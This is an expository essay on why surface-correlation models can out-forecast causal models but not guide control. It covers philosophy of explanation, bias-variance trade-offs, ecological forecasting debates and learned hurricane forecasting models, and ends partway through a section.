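# Prediction and control without explanation: when models of surface correlations outperform causal models

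## What are prediction, control and explanation, and how do they come apart?

People build models for different reasons. A weather forecaster wants to know what will happen tomorrow, a doctor wants to make a patient better, and a historian may only want to know why something happened. The best explanation of a system often doesn't give the best forecasts or the best way to manage it. In fields as different as meteorology and economics, models of correlations alone have sometimes forecast better than causal models, and people have managed systems that nobody could explain.

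A surface model describes which observed variables go together, but not what causes what. A causal model also describes what would happen to some variables if someone set others from outside. Predicting an outcome means stating it before knowing it. The outcome may already have happened. Douglas, in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, counts a claim as a prediction whenever the person making it does not yet have the evidence. Controlling a system means acting on it so that an observed outcome reaches a chosen value or stays near it. Many controllers do this by feedback, adjusting each action to the error just observed. Explaining an outcome means saying why it occurs and how it would differ if its causes were different.

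### The falling barometer

When a barometer's needle drops, a storm often follows some hours later. Anyone who has watched this happen a few times can use the needle to forecast storms without knowing any meteorology. But the needle's drop does not explain the storm, and pushing the needle back up would not prevent it. Low air pressure causes both. It is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even if neither affects the other.

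Some invented numbers show how large the gap between prediction and control can be. Suppose that air pressure is low on 200 days out of 1,000, and that storms follow on 70% of those days and on 5% of the rest. A barometer reads low on 90% of the low-pressure days and, wrongly, on 10% of the others. That makes 260 days with a low reading, and storms follow on 130 of them. The chance of a storm is therefore 50% after a low reading and about 7% after any other reading. But if someone pushes the needle to "low" every morning, storms still follow on 180 days out of 1,000, or 18%, the same as if they pushed it to "high" every morning.

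Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, writes the two quantities differently. P(Y | X) is the probability of Y among the cases where X happens to hold. P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y when someone intervenes, that is, sets X from outside. If Z is the only confounder, the two come out as

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, Z) P(Z | X)

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z) P(Z)

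with each sum running over the values of Z. Only the weights differ. A low reading makes low pressure more likely, so the observer weights the low-pressure days heavily. A needle that someone has pushed carries no news about the pressure, so the ordinary frequencies apply: 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.18. The treatment effect of the needle, meaning the difference that moving it makes to the storm, is zero.

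The second formula lets an analyst work out the result of an action from records in which nobody intervened, but only if the analyst already knows that Z is the confounder and has measured it. Pearl points out that in this three-variable case no data on the three variables could confirm or refute that assumption, so the answer depends entirely on it. An effect is identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions determine a unique answer. If they don't, a larger sample will not help. In one of Pearl's examples, a shop's sales records do not on their own show what would happen if the shop doubled its prices, because customers may react differently than they did to past price rises.

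A barometer's owner may never notice at home that carrying it up a mountain also makes the needle drop, even with no storm on the way. Statisticians call this distribution shift, because the conditions in which the owner uses the rule differ from those in which the owner learned it. Someone who knows that the needle responds to air pressure, which falls with altitude, would expect the false alarm.

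### Hempel's thesis that explanation and prediction share one logic

In the mid-twentieth century, many philosophers of science would have resisted separating prediction from explanation in this way. The standard account, from Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), treated an explanation as a deductive argument. Its premises state general laws and particular starting conditions, and its conclusion describes the event. The premises must be true, testable and sufficient to entail the conclusion, and the conclusion must not follow without the laws.

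Hempel and Oppenheim open with a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The heat reaches the glass tube first, so the tube expands, giving the mercury more room, and the mercury's level falls. Then the mercury warms too, and because it expands much more than glass, its level rises. Both the fall and the rise follow logically from the laws of thermal expansion and the facts about the thermometer. Someone who had those premises beforehand could have used the same argument to predict both. Hempel and Oppenheim therefore call the difference between explaining and predicting only "pragmatic", since it depends on whether the event or the argument came first. They also held that science can anticipate and control events only to the extent that it can explain them.

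Philosophers came to call this the symmetry thesis. It is the view that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation.

The barometer is a counterexample to the second claim. Douglas notes that one can deduce coming rain from a falling barometer in what looks like the approved form, but the barometer does not explain the rain. The flagpole example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, avoids the objection that the link between barometers and rain is too unreliable to count as a law. When the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, a pole of height h casts a shadow of length s = h / tan θ. The laws of optics and the height of the pole explain the length of the shadow. The same laws and the length of the shadow also let us deduce the height of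 the pole, h = s tan θ, just as rigorously. Surveyors can use this deduction, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is as tall as it is.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon concluded that an explanation has to cite causes, and that a valid deduction can miss them. He first hoped to recover causes from statistics alone, by finding the factors that change an outcome's probability. This fails because different causal structures can produce the same pattern of correlations. If A causes B and B causes C, then A and C correlate, but the correlation vanishes among cases with the same B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the same pattern appears if B instead causes both A and C. A surface model that fits one structure perfectly therefore fits the other perfectly too, although setting A would change C only in the first.

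In 1959 the philosopher Michael Scriven used evolutionary biology to challenge the other claim, that explanations are potential predictions. He argued that the field succeeds at its purpose, which lies "in the tasks of explanation, not in those of prediction" (quoted in Douglas). Biologists can explain how a species arose even if none of them could have predicted it. Scriven also gave a medical example. Only people with syphilis develop paresis, a form of paralysis, so the earlier infection seems to explain why a given patient has it. Yet few people with syphilis develop paresis, so a doctor would have predicted that the patient would not. Hempel replied that a necessary condition is not enough for an explanation, or else we could explain a man's winning a lottery by saying that he had bought a ticket.

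That reply has some force, and Hempel continued to defend this half of the thesis. But he conceded that the other half was open to question, which weakened the claim of symmetry. The questioned half matters more for comparing models, because an argument can predict very well without explaining anything.

### Babylonian and Greek astronomy

The historian and philosopher Stephen Toulmin found the same split between two ancient traditions. Babylonian astronomers kept careful records over centuries and extracted numerical patterns from them, such as the return of eclipses after 223 lunar months. According to Toulmin and June Goodfield's *The Fabric of the Heavens*, as summarised by the science blogging site Science 2.0, these astronomers forecast extremely well but could not say why their forecasts worked. Greek thinkers, beginning with those of Ionia on the coast of what is now Turkey, proposed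 explanations but remained comparatively poor forecasters for a long time. Anaximander, for example, proposed that the sun and moon were openings in great rings of fire. His theory described what the lights in the sky are and how they move, but nobody could have used it to predict the date of an eclipse.

"Without theory" may be too strong for the Babylonians. Rochberg (2018), a historian of their astronomy, agrees that the predictive schemes have no clear physical reference, nothing that corresponds to Anaximander's rings, but argues that the astronomers reasoned by modelling, adapting their schemes to capture how the phenomena behaved. So they had fairly sophisticated models but no commitment about what the models stood for. The case also provides no evidence about control, because no one could change the moon's motion.

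### What-if questions and effective strategies

The philosopher James Woodward offers an influential alternative to the view that explanation is deduction from laws. Watts's *Prediction, Causation, and Interpretation in Social Science* reduces his account to one question: what would have happened to Y had X been different? This resolves the earlier puzzles. A shorter pole would have cast a shorter shadow, but shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its tip would not have changed the pole. Likewise, a different air pressure would have changed the weather, but moving the barometer needle would not have.

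On this account explanation and control are close relatives, since both depend on what follows from a change. They are still not the same. Knowing that aspirin relieves headaches in general is enough to recommend it. Whether the aspirin relieved *this* headache is a harder question, and Pearl places it on a higher level than questions about actions, because nobody can run the same afternoon again without the pill. Watts makes a related complaint about social science. Researchers there often say they want causal explanations and then judge an explanation by whether it makes sense of what they already know happened. An account can pass that test and predict nothing. (Some good explanations may not cite causes at all. Douglas gives Peter Lipton's example of air force pilots who seemed to fly worse after praise and better after criticism, when in fact unusually good and unusually bad flights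 both tend to precede ordinary ones.)

The classic argument that control depends on causes comes from Cartwright's *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979). It begins with a letter from TIAA, a company that insured college teachers. People with TIAA policies lived longer on average than customers of commercial insurers, but the company added that buying a policy would not lengthen anyone's life. An actuary can use this correlation, but a person who wants to live longer cannot. Cartwright holds that this difference is an objective fact that no list of correlations contains.

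Collecting more correlations isn't enough to show what causes what, because a correlation can reverse when the population is divided into groups. Suppose that smoking causes heart disease, that exercise prevents it more strongly, and that smokers exercise much more than non-smokers. Smokers as a whole may then have less heart disease than non-smokers, even though smoking looks harmful both among people who exercise and among people who don't. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Comparing smokers with non-smokers within each group, then averaging the results according to each group's share of the whole population, corrects for it. The same weighting gave 18% for the pushed needle.

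To compare like with like, we have to decide which similarities matter. Cartwright illustrates the problem with the graduate school at Berkeley, which had admitted a smaller share of its female applicants than of its male ones. When researchers split the figures among 85 departments, the gap disappeared in most of them, because women had tended to apply to departments with high rejection rates. That split seems to clear the university of discrimination. If the gap had instead disappeared when someone sorted the applicants by their skill at roller skating, no one would accept that as a defence, even though the arithmetic would be the same. We trust the split by department because we already believe that applying to a crowded department causes rejection and that skating does not. We can't get that belief from the numbers, so anyone who wants to sort good strategies from bad has to bring some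 causal knowledge to the data.

### Causal knowledge without a mechanism

Cartwright's argument does not require a correct theory of why an action works. In another of Cartwright's examples, the builders of a canal in Central America discovered that spraying oil on the swamps checked malaria and that burying contaminated blankets did nothing. This was true whatever theory of malaria they held, so an engineer who blamed bad air from the swamps would have got the same benefit as one who knew about mosquitoes.

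This is black-box causal knowledge, which means knowing that an action changes an outcome, and by how much, without knowing the mechanism (the parts and steps by which the cause brings about its effect). People usually get it by trying the action, most reliably in a randomised trial. It goes beyond what a surface model offers because it concerns P(Y | do(X)). It also explains a little, since the builders could say that there would have been more malaria without the oil. But they could not say whether draining the swamp or putting screens on the windows would also work. Someone who knows that the oil kills mosquito larvae at the water's surface, and that adult mosquitoes carry the disease, can answer both questions before trying either measure.

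Much of what passes for control without explanation is of this kind, and psychology has a history of this confusion. Watson (1913), in *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, gave the discipline a new theoretical goal, "the prediction and control of behavior", to replace the analysis of conscious states by introspection. The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 12* reproduces a passage in which B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviourist of the next generation, quotes the phrase with approval and remarks that Watson chose the words carefully.

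Watson's practice suggests that he still relied on causes, though the slogan is easily read as rejecting them. When he studied seabirds at Tortugas, he could not control their food, water or light, but he found that he could steer their reactions to some extent by using the nest and the egg or young as stimuli. He was changing the stimuli and observing how the birds responded. The behaviourists stopped explaining behaviour by inner states, but they still held that stimuli cause responses, and their hope of controlling behaviour depended on that link.

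### Three claims

Three different claims tend to travel under the same banner, and evidence for one of them is often taken as evidence for the rest.

The weakest claim is that prediction does not need explanation. The barometer is already proof of this, because it predicts storms without explaining them. The version worth testing is that surface models often predict better than the best available causal models. This can happen for purely statistical reasons, even when the causal model is true.

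A stronger claim is that control does not need explanation. If "explanation" means giving a mechanism, the example of oiling the swamps shows that this is sometimes true. If the claim is that a person can control an outcome using correlations alone, with no causal knowledge, Cartwright's argument counts against it, and a supporter has to produce counterexamples.

Success at forecasting and control would not establish the strongest claim, that nobody needs explanation for any purpose that matters. Scientists may have used explanations earlier, to decide what to measure or which action to try. Douglas, who accepts that the symmetry thesis failed, argues that explanations are tools for generating new predictions. If that is right, even a scientist who cared only about prediction would have a reason to want explanations.

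## How can a false or theory-free model predict better than the true one?

A model with the right causes can still forecast badly if a limited sample gives poor estimates of its parameters. A farmer may know that fertiliser and rainfall both raise crop yield, but eight harvests are hardly enough to work out how much each raises it. A cruder model with fewer parameters may then forecast better, even if it is false.

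### Noise, bias and variance

Suppose that an outcome Y depends on some measured variables x through a true function f, plus random noise ε with an average of zero and a variance of σ²:

Y = f(x) + ε

An analyst who doesn't know f fits an approximation, f̂, to a sample. Another sample would have given a slightly different f̂. Let E[f̂(x)] be the average prediction at x over all the samples of that size that the analyst might have drawn. The error on a new case then has three parts:

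Y − f̂(x) = ε + (f(x) − E[f̂(x)]) + (E[f̂(x)] − f̂(x))

To get the expected prediction error, square this and average it over new cases and possible samples. The cross terms vanish, because the noise in a new case has nothing to do with the old sample, and because the deviations of f̂(x) from its own average cancel out. Three terms remain:

expected prediction error = σ² + (E[f̂(x)] − f(x))² + Var(f̂(x))

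A model's expected squared prediction error has three parts. The first is noise, which no model can remove. The second is squared bias, the error that would remain even if the analyst could average over endless samples, because the model has the wrong form. The third is variance, the error that comes from having only one sample.

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, uses this standard result to explain why two careful statisticians might choose different models for the same data. A statistician who is testing a theory wants as little bias as possible, since a biased model misrepresents the theory. A forecaster wants only to minimize the total error, and will accept some bias if that reduces variance by more.

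A forecast made with the exact f would have no bias and no variance, so its average squared error would be σ², the lowest possible for any forecast from the same x. A false model can therefore predict better only than an estimate of f.

### Leaving out a true cause

Shmueli's appendix works through the case of a linear model with two true causes:

Y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ε

The rival model uses x₁ alone, so it is false. Shmueli reports a general result by Wu, Harris and McAuley (2007) for models of this kind. Leaving out q of the true causes lowers the expected prediction error when

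qσ² > β₂′X₂′(I − H₁)X₂β₂

The left side is the reduction in variance from using the smaller model. Each estimated coefficient adds σ² to the predictions' variance summed over the sample, so dropping q coefficients removes qσ².

The right side is the squared bias that the omission introduces, also summed over the sample. X₂ is a table with a row for each case and a column for each omitted variable, and β₂ lists those variables' true coefficients, so X₂β₂ is their contribution to each outcome. H₁ is a matrix that replaces any column of numbers with its best linear approximation from the variables still in the model. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a column unchanged, so multiplying by I − H₁ keeps only the part of the omitted contribution that the remaining variables can't reproduce. The primes denote transposed matrices, and multiplying by them here squares that part and adds it up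 over the cases.

Suppose that x₁ and x₂ each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.8, that β₂ is 0.3 and that σ is 1. Then x₁ accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the variance of x₂, which leaves 36%. The left side is 1, and the right side is 0.3² × 0.36 × n = 0.0324n, where n is the number of cases. Dropping x₂ therefore helps only when there are fewer than about 31 cases. If the new cases have the same values of x₁ and x₂ as the sample, the expected error is 1 + 2/n with both causes and 1 + 1/n + 0.0324 with x₁ alone.

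| Cases in the sample | Error with both causes | Error with x₁ alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.200 | 1.132 |
| 20 | 1.100 | 1.082 |
| 31 | 1.065 | 1.065 |
| 100 | 1.020 | 1.042 |
| 1,000 | 1.002 | 1.033 |

The false model's advantage is modest here, less than 2% at 20 cases. Shmueli lists four conditions that favour it. Noisy data raise the left side of the inequality. Small coefficients on the omitted variables lower the right side, and so does a small sample or an omitted variable that barely varies. A high correlation between the predictors also helps, because x₁ can then stand in for x₂. If the predictors were uncorrelated in this example, the break-even point would fall to about 11 cases.

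This substitution makes the smaller model misleading as a guide to action. Without x₂, the estimated coefficient of x₁ converges to β₁ + 0.8 × 0.3, or β₁ + 0.24, because a high x₁ usually comes with a high x₂. The extra 0.24 is useful for forecasting, but if someone raised x₁ by one unit and left x₂ alone, Y would change only by β₁. Anyone who took the smaller model's coefficient as the treatment effect would be wrong by 0.24, however many cases they had. The inequality therefore supports the claim that prediction doesn't need a true account of causes, but it doesn't support the same claim about control.

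This trade-off also means that good forecasts don't show that a model is true. Shmueli quotes Hagerty and Srinivasan, who showed in 1991 that a simpler, "less true" model can predict better than a truer one. They warned applied researchers not to assume that the better predictor is the truer model. Formulas that weight every predictor equally are the extreme case of the trade-off, since they leave no weights to estimate.

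### What a forecaster may use

Besides variance, measurement problems can make a true model predict worse than a false or theory-free one. Theories are often about things that nobody can measure directly, such as trust or health, so an analyst has to use a questionnaire or a count of visits to the doctor instead. A theory can be right about trust even if the questionnaire predicts little.

Forecasters also have more freedom in choosing variables. Shmueli notes that even missing data can be a useful predictor. If companies that commit fraud tend to leave certain entries out of their financial statements, the gaps help identify them, although leaving an entry blank doesn't cause fraud. Similarly, someone forecasting the final price of an online auction halfway through can use the number of bidders so far. A researcher estimating what causes high prices may have to leave that number out, because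 prices and bidding affect each other and including it would distort the estimates.

Sometimes a predictive model has to leave out a variable that belongs in an explanation. The barrel in which a wine ages affects its quality, but it's no help to someone who has to forecast the quality while the grapes are still on the vine.

A surface model can also be complex. Analysts with enough data can tolerate the variance of very flexible models, as the builders of learned weather models do.

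Researchers can easily overlook all this if they judge a model by how well it fits the sample used to build it. With ordinary least squares, adding a variable never worsens that fit, so the larger model looks at least as good even when it forecasts worse. The usual remedy is to hold some cases back and test the model on those. Shmueli and Koppius searched 1,072 papers from two leading information systems journals and found 52 empirical papers that made predictive claims, of which only seven had built or tested their predictions properly.

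### Forecasting a chaotic population

In the regression example, the model that predicts better includes fewer causes than the true one. Perretti, Munch and Sugihara (2013), in *Model-free forecasting outperforms the correct mechanistic model for simulated and experimental data*, set up a harder test for theory-free methods. They simulated animal populations from known equations, then fitted those same equations to the simulated counts. The mechanistic model therefore had the right form, and only its parameters were unknown.

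The simplest of the equations was the logistic map:

N(t+1) = r N(t) (1 − N(t)/K)

Here N(t) is the population in year t, r is its growth rate, and K, the carrying capacity, sets its scale. A small population grows, but a large one exhausts its resources and crashes. For most values of r above about 3.57, the population behaves chaotically, so tiny differences in its starting size become large. With r = 3.7, populations that start at 40% and 41% of K are still close after five years, at 91% and 92%. After ten years they are at 53% and 83%.

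Perretti and colleagues estimated the parameters by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard technique that samples possible parameter values, most often drawing those that best account for the data. The estimates were often far from the values that had generated the data, so the correct equations gave inaccurate forecasts.

The most accurate short-term forecasts came from state-space reconstruction, a method that involves no biology. To forecast next year's count, an analyst takes the last few counts, say three, and searches the record for the most similar runs of three. The forecast is the average of the counts that followed those runs, with more weight on the closest matches.

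This method works even when the population also depends on predators or food that nobody has counted, because these leave traces in the population's own history. A theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens gives conditions under which enough past values of one variable identify the state of the whole system. In the simulations with several interacting variables, the method did best even though it used a record of only one of them.

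*Prediction in Projection* (2018) lists successful uses of such methods on measles outbreaks, marine phytoplankton and the fluctuations of a laser. These "model-free" methods use no theory about the system, but they still depend on assumptions. The paper points out that an analyst has to choose how many past values to compare and how far apart to space them, and that good choices are hard to find.

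### Why the correct equations lost

In their reply, *Does "model-free" forecasting really outperform the "true" model?* (2013), the ecologists Florian Hartig and Carsten Dormann attributed the true model's worse predictions to the method used to fit it. They recreated the logistic example with r = 3.7, small random shocks to the population and errors of roughly 20% in the counts. Each simulated record covered 100 years, 50 for fitting the model and 50 for testing it.

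Chaos has an odd consequence for forecasts far into the future. Let the population vary around its long-run mean with standard deviation s. A forecaster who always predicts the mean will have a typical error of s. Now suppose that another forecaster runs the true equation forward with the true parameters. After enough years, small shocks have separated the run from the real population so thoroughly that the two are unrelated, though both still vary around the same mean with the same standard deviation. The variance of the difference between two unrelated quantities is the sum of their variances:

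s² + s² = 2s²

The typical error is therefore √2 × s, about 41% more than the error from predicting the mean.

This penalty comes from using a single run as the forecast, not from knowing the true equation. Averaging many runs of the true model, each with its own random shocks, would give a long-range forecast close to the mean, with an error close to s.

Fitting the model to one long series has a similar problem. Even with the correct parameters, a simulated path soon diverges from the data, so a wrong value of r that produces a stable population near the mean can appear to fit better. In Hartig and Dormann's simulations, the estimates of r were too low, in the range where populations are stable, and the method made up for the missing variability by overestimating the errors in the counts. These wrong values gave worse short-term forecasts than the true ones, but better long-term forecasts.

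Following earlier work by Pisarenko and Sornette, they fixed this by cutting the 50 years into ten five-year pieces and letting each piece have its own unknown starting population. Five years is too short for the paths to drift far apart. With this change, the estimates of r were nearly unbiased, and the forecasts were only slightly worse than those from the true parameters.

They reported that the repaired model also beat the theory-free methods at short range. That comparison is weaker than the rest because they relied on error figures Perretti's team had published instead of running those methods themselves. They also tested only the simplest of the four population models in the original study, and conjectured that the repair would work for the others.

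### The "true model" myth

Perretti, Munch and Sugihara answered in *The "true model" myth* (2013). They accepted that the repair gives reasonable estimates for the logistic map, but asked whether ecologists ever know the true model of a real population. They then generated data from a slightly different equation, the theta-logistic:

N(t+1) = r N(t) (1 − (N(t)/K)^θ)

This model is the logistic map when θ = 1. Perretti and colleagues simulated a population with θ = 4, fitted the ordinary logistic map by Hartig and Dormann's method, and got poor forecasts. The fitted model also consistently indicated stable dynamics, although the simulated population was often chaotic. The usual diagnostic checks did not reveal the problem, and the data had no counting errors that could explain it. State-space reconstruction had a substantially lower forecast error.

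This is a good argument about practice, but it doesn't support the original claim, because the first paper was about a model with the correct equations and this one is about a model with the wrong ones. In the error decomposition, the new example has bias from the model's form, which better fitting would not remove. The example may also be a little unfair to the modeller. The logistic curve peaks when the population is half of K, whereas the theta-logistic curve with θ = 4 peaks at about two-thirds of K. With no errors in the counts, anyone who plotted each year's population against the previous year's would probably have noticed that the logistic curve was the wrong shape.

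A later paper, *Why preferring parametric forecasting to nonparametric methods?*, takes up the same theta-logistic example and argues that modellers can detect such failures by simulating data from the fitted model and checking whether the simulations resemble the real record. If the simulations match, more of them will show how large the forecast errors are likely to be. The paper holds that theory-free forecasts have no comparable measure of reliability. That seems too strong, since modellers can test these forecasts on a held-back part of the record, although this is hard when the record is short.

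Many records are so short and noisy that even state-space reconstruction may need more or better data than they provide. *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* cites a comparison of forecasts for wild animal populations in which the most accurate model repeated the latest observation, a rule with no parameters to estimate.

### The Canadian lynx

The number of lynx that trappers caught each year in the Mackenzie River district of Canada from 1821 to 1934 is one of the most heavily studied records in ecology. The catch rose and fell in a cycle of nine or ten years. Lynx eat snowshoe hares, so a natural causal model includes both populations, with lynx multiplying when hares are plentiful and starving when they have eaten too many.

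Statisticians have more often fitted autoregressions, surface models that forecast each year's lynx numbers from those of preceding years. A popular version, the threshold autoregression, switches between two sets of coefficients depending on whether lynx were scarce or plentiful two years earlier.

The statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *Using predator-prey models on the Canadian lynx series* describes a case in which the causal model predicted better. Cavan Reilly and Angelique Zeringue fitted a small predator-prey model to the first 80 years of the series and forecast the remaining 34. Their typical error (the root mean square) was 1,480 lynx. A threshold autoregression with more than twice as many parameters had an error of 1,600, even though it was fitted to the whole series, including the years to be forecast. When autoregressions of this kind were fitted to the first 80 years alone,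 their forecasts soon flattened towards the mean and missed the cycle.

Readers of the post added two simple forecasts for comparison. Predicting the mean of the first 80 years for every later year gives an error of 1,825, so the predator-prey model's error was about a fifth lower. Copying the numbers from 1824 to 1857 as the forecast for 1900 to 1933, almost the same test period, gives an error of only 1,131. One reader pointed out that this isn't a fair forecast if someone picked the starting year by looking at the later peaks. But the result suggests that much of the score depends on getting the timing of the cycle right.

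The winning model wasn't true either. An ecologist objected in the comments that its hares would multiply without limit if there were no lynx, and that its lynx never get full. The record may also exaggerate the peaks, because trappers probably worked harder when lynx were abundant. But the model had a rough version of the right mechanism and few parameters. A theory can reduce variance, just as omitting a variable does, by ruling out most of the patterns a more flexible model could fit.

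Lai and Wong (2006), in *Combining domain knowledge and statistical models in time series analysis*, got a different result from the same series by making shorter forecasts. They set aside the last 12 years and forecast each one from data ending one or two years earlier. Their mechanistic model was logistic, with a biological ceiling on growth and slower growth when lynx numbers had been higher in earlier years. They compared it with two autoregressions and a hybrid that added a flexible statistical correction to the logistic model. The table gives the average errors on a logarithmic scale, where 0.05 is an error of about 12% and 0.075 is about 19%.

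| Model | One year ahead | Two years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible autoregression | 0.055 | 0.095 |
| Threshold autoregression | 0.073 | 0.112 |
| Mechanistic logistic model | 0.075 | 0.117 |
| Hybrid | 0.050 | 0.098 |

The mechanistic model did worst at both ranges, though it was only very slightly worse than the threshold autoregression, and the test covered only 12 years. The difference in range probably explains much of the contrast with Reilly and Zeringue's result. Forecasting 34 years ahead requires a model that keeps the cycle going, whereas a forecaster looking one year ahead already knows where the lynx are in their cycle and needs only a good local rule for what comes next.

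The hybrid's success suggests that forecasters don't always have to choose between theory and correlation. Lai and Wong applied the correction only where they had observations to support it, and relied on the biology elsewhere. Lagergren, Reeder and colleagues also found that combining the two approaches improved forecasts for a population of cannibalistic flour beetles (*Forecasting and uncertainty quantification using a hybrid of mechanistic and non-mechanistic models*).

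### When a causal model loses

Whether mechanistic or purely statistical models forecast epidemics better depends heavily on the situation. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* compared 14 models of both kinds on outbreaks from a detailed simulator of COVID-19, and each model was the best at some point and the worst at another. But in *Inference of transmission dynamics and retrospective forecast of invasive meningococcal disease*, three mechanistic models consistently made better point forecasts than a standard autoregression at every horizon from one to six months ahead.

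When a causal model predicts worse than a false or theory-free one, the result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the cause. *Hybrid Modeling and Prediction of Dynamical Systems* (2017) names two separate weaknesses of mechanistic forecasts: poor estimates of the parameters and the current state, and a mismatch between the equations and the system. Only the mismatch counts against the theory. A model with the true structure but badly estimated parameters can predict worse than a false model, but better data or a better fitting method may reverse the result.

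Modellers can often check whether poor estimation explains a poor forecast. They can generate artificial data from their theory, using parameters they have chosen, and see whether their fitting method recovers those parameters. If it can't, even though the theory is true of the artificial data, then a poor forecast of the real system is weak evidence that the theory is wrong.

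## Why do learned weather models often beat physics-based ones, and where do they fail?

Ecologists do not know the true equations for lynx and hares, so a surface model may beat theirs only because their theory is poor. The laws of motion and heat that govern the air, by contrast, are well established, and forecasters have spent decades learning to solve the equations by computer. Yet neural networks with none of these laws built in now make better forecasts than physics-based models on most standard measures.

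### Two ways to compute a forecast

A physics-based forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. Observations from stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites leave large gaps, so forecasters take a recent forecast for the present hour and adjust it towards the new observations, a step called data assimilation. A computer then divides the atmosphere into cells and uses the laws of physics to calculate how the air in each will change over the next few minutes. It repeats the calculation until it reaches the forecast day. Clouds and gusts are often smaller than a cell, so modellers represent their combined effect with approximate formulas, called parameterisations, which are a major source of error.

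Forecasters also run the model dozens of times from slightly different starting states. This set of runs is called an ensemble, and its spread shows how uncertain the forecast is. The usual benchmarks are the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' 50-member ensemble and its single high-resolution run, HRES.

A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network, a very flexible formula with a huge number of adjustable parameters. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, write the common form as

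x(t + Δt) = NN(x(t))

Here NN is the network and x(t) is the state of the whole atmosphere at time t, given as temperature, wind, humidity and other variables at many heights above each point of a global grid. The time step Δt is usually between 6 and 24 hours. The training examples come from about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physics-based model. Most developers use the European Centre's reanalysis, ERA5. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the difference between its output and the state that actually followed. To forecast ten days ahead in six-hour steps, the user runs the network 40 times, feeding each output back in as the next input.

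The network is a very large surface model, fitted to which states of the atmosphere follow which. Its formula contains no rule that differences in pressure move air. Once trained, it also takes less computation to run than a physics-based model, often by a factor of 10,000 or more.

### Hurricanes in 2025 and 2026

Tropical cyclones are a demanding test because forecasters must get both track and strength right. Broad air currents steer the storm, but its strength depends on fine detail near the core, so forecasters have traditionally used different models for the two. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) announced a paper in *Nature* on a single learned model for both. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts of track, strength and wind extent were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. For track, the earlier model was the European Centre's ensemble; for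 strength, it was HWRF, a specialised hurricane model with a much finer grid. Google DeepMind estimates that the extra day equals about a decade of progress at the pace of the last 20 years.

Google DeepMind trained its cyclone model on global weather and on records of nearly 5,000 past storms. At each step, the model predicts the weather six hours ahead and 16 measurements of any cyclone, including its peak wind and central pressure, according to *WeatherNext Cyclones*. Predicting these measurements helps it forecast a cyclone's strength even though its grid points are 28 km apart, too far to show the core properly. Google DeepMind says the full explanation for the model's accuracy at that resolution is still an open question.

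The model has also done well on storms that had not yet happened. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, gives average errors for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September 2026. DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors of any publicly available model and beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts by as much as 30% at five days. Its forecasts of storm strength were only about as accurate as the official ones, and the best results came from a method that blends several models and corrects their recent biases.

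Part of the gap with the official forecasts arises because the centre knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. Officials can't plan an evacuation around a track that swings every six hours. DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which passed Hawaii in September, initially jumped around far more than the centre's, though their track errors were much smaller.

In October, Hurricane Isaias hit the Florida panhandle. The physics-based ensembles had favoured a weaker, slower storm that would make landfall farther west and at least 24 hours later than it did. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports that DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days ahead, and came closest on location. Learned ensembles from the European Centre and the United States also beat their physics-based counterparts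 on track by a wide margin. But this is one storm, and the physics-based ensembles' track errors were more than double their five-year average.

James Franklin, who compiled the season's figures, and Wallace Hogsett, whose company analysed Isaias, both co-wrote the *Nature* paper, so a check by a separate group is useful. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), from the French research institute INRIA and the insurer AXA, found much the same for 2025 in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*. They tested FGN, which Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* and which is the type of network behind WeatherNext. They scored each ensemble by how much probability it gave to the places where the storm went, and FGN beat the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on about 90% of 41 storms.

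In the same test, the strongest winds in FGN's global wind fields were usually too weak, whereas the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. FGN probably learned this error from its training data, because ERA5 also understates the peak winds of cyclones. The European Centre's own learned model forecast storm strength worse in 2025 than a simple average of past storms would have, by Lowry's account. The centre has since added a small statistical correction, which cut the error by a factor of three in tests on that year's storms. The coarse forecast therefore did contain information about storm strength, even though its raw winds were wrong. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* describes the correction as fixing a major systematic weakness, although the timing of the most extreme strengthening remains hard to predict.

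### How coarse data can make forecasts better

Neural networks can forecast the weather after training on 40 years of records, though meteorologists had good reasons to doubt that this would work. An older way to forecast from past data was to find a day in the records that closely resembled today and see what followed, much as state-space reconstruction does for animal populations. Finding a good match for the whole atmosphere would require about 10³⁰ years of records, according to one estimate from 1994.

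Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that coarse training data explains much of this success. ERA5 leaves out small eddies and individual clouds, and a network with a 24-hour step skips everything that comes and goes within a day. The researchers call this loss of detail coarse-graining.

They first trained one network on ERA5 to predict the next day's weather, then trained an identical one with the inputs and outputs swapped to "predict" the day before. They correlated the predicted and actual departures from normal in a standard map of the middle atmosphere, and counted a forecast as skilful while the correlation stayed above 0.6. The forward network was skilful up to 9.1 days ahead, and the backward one up to 6.5 days into the past.

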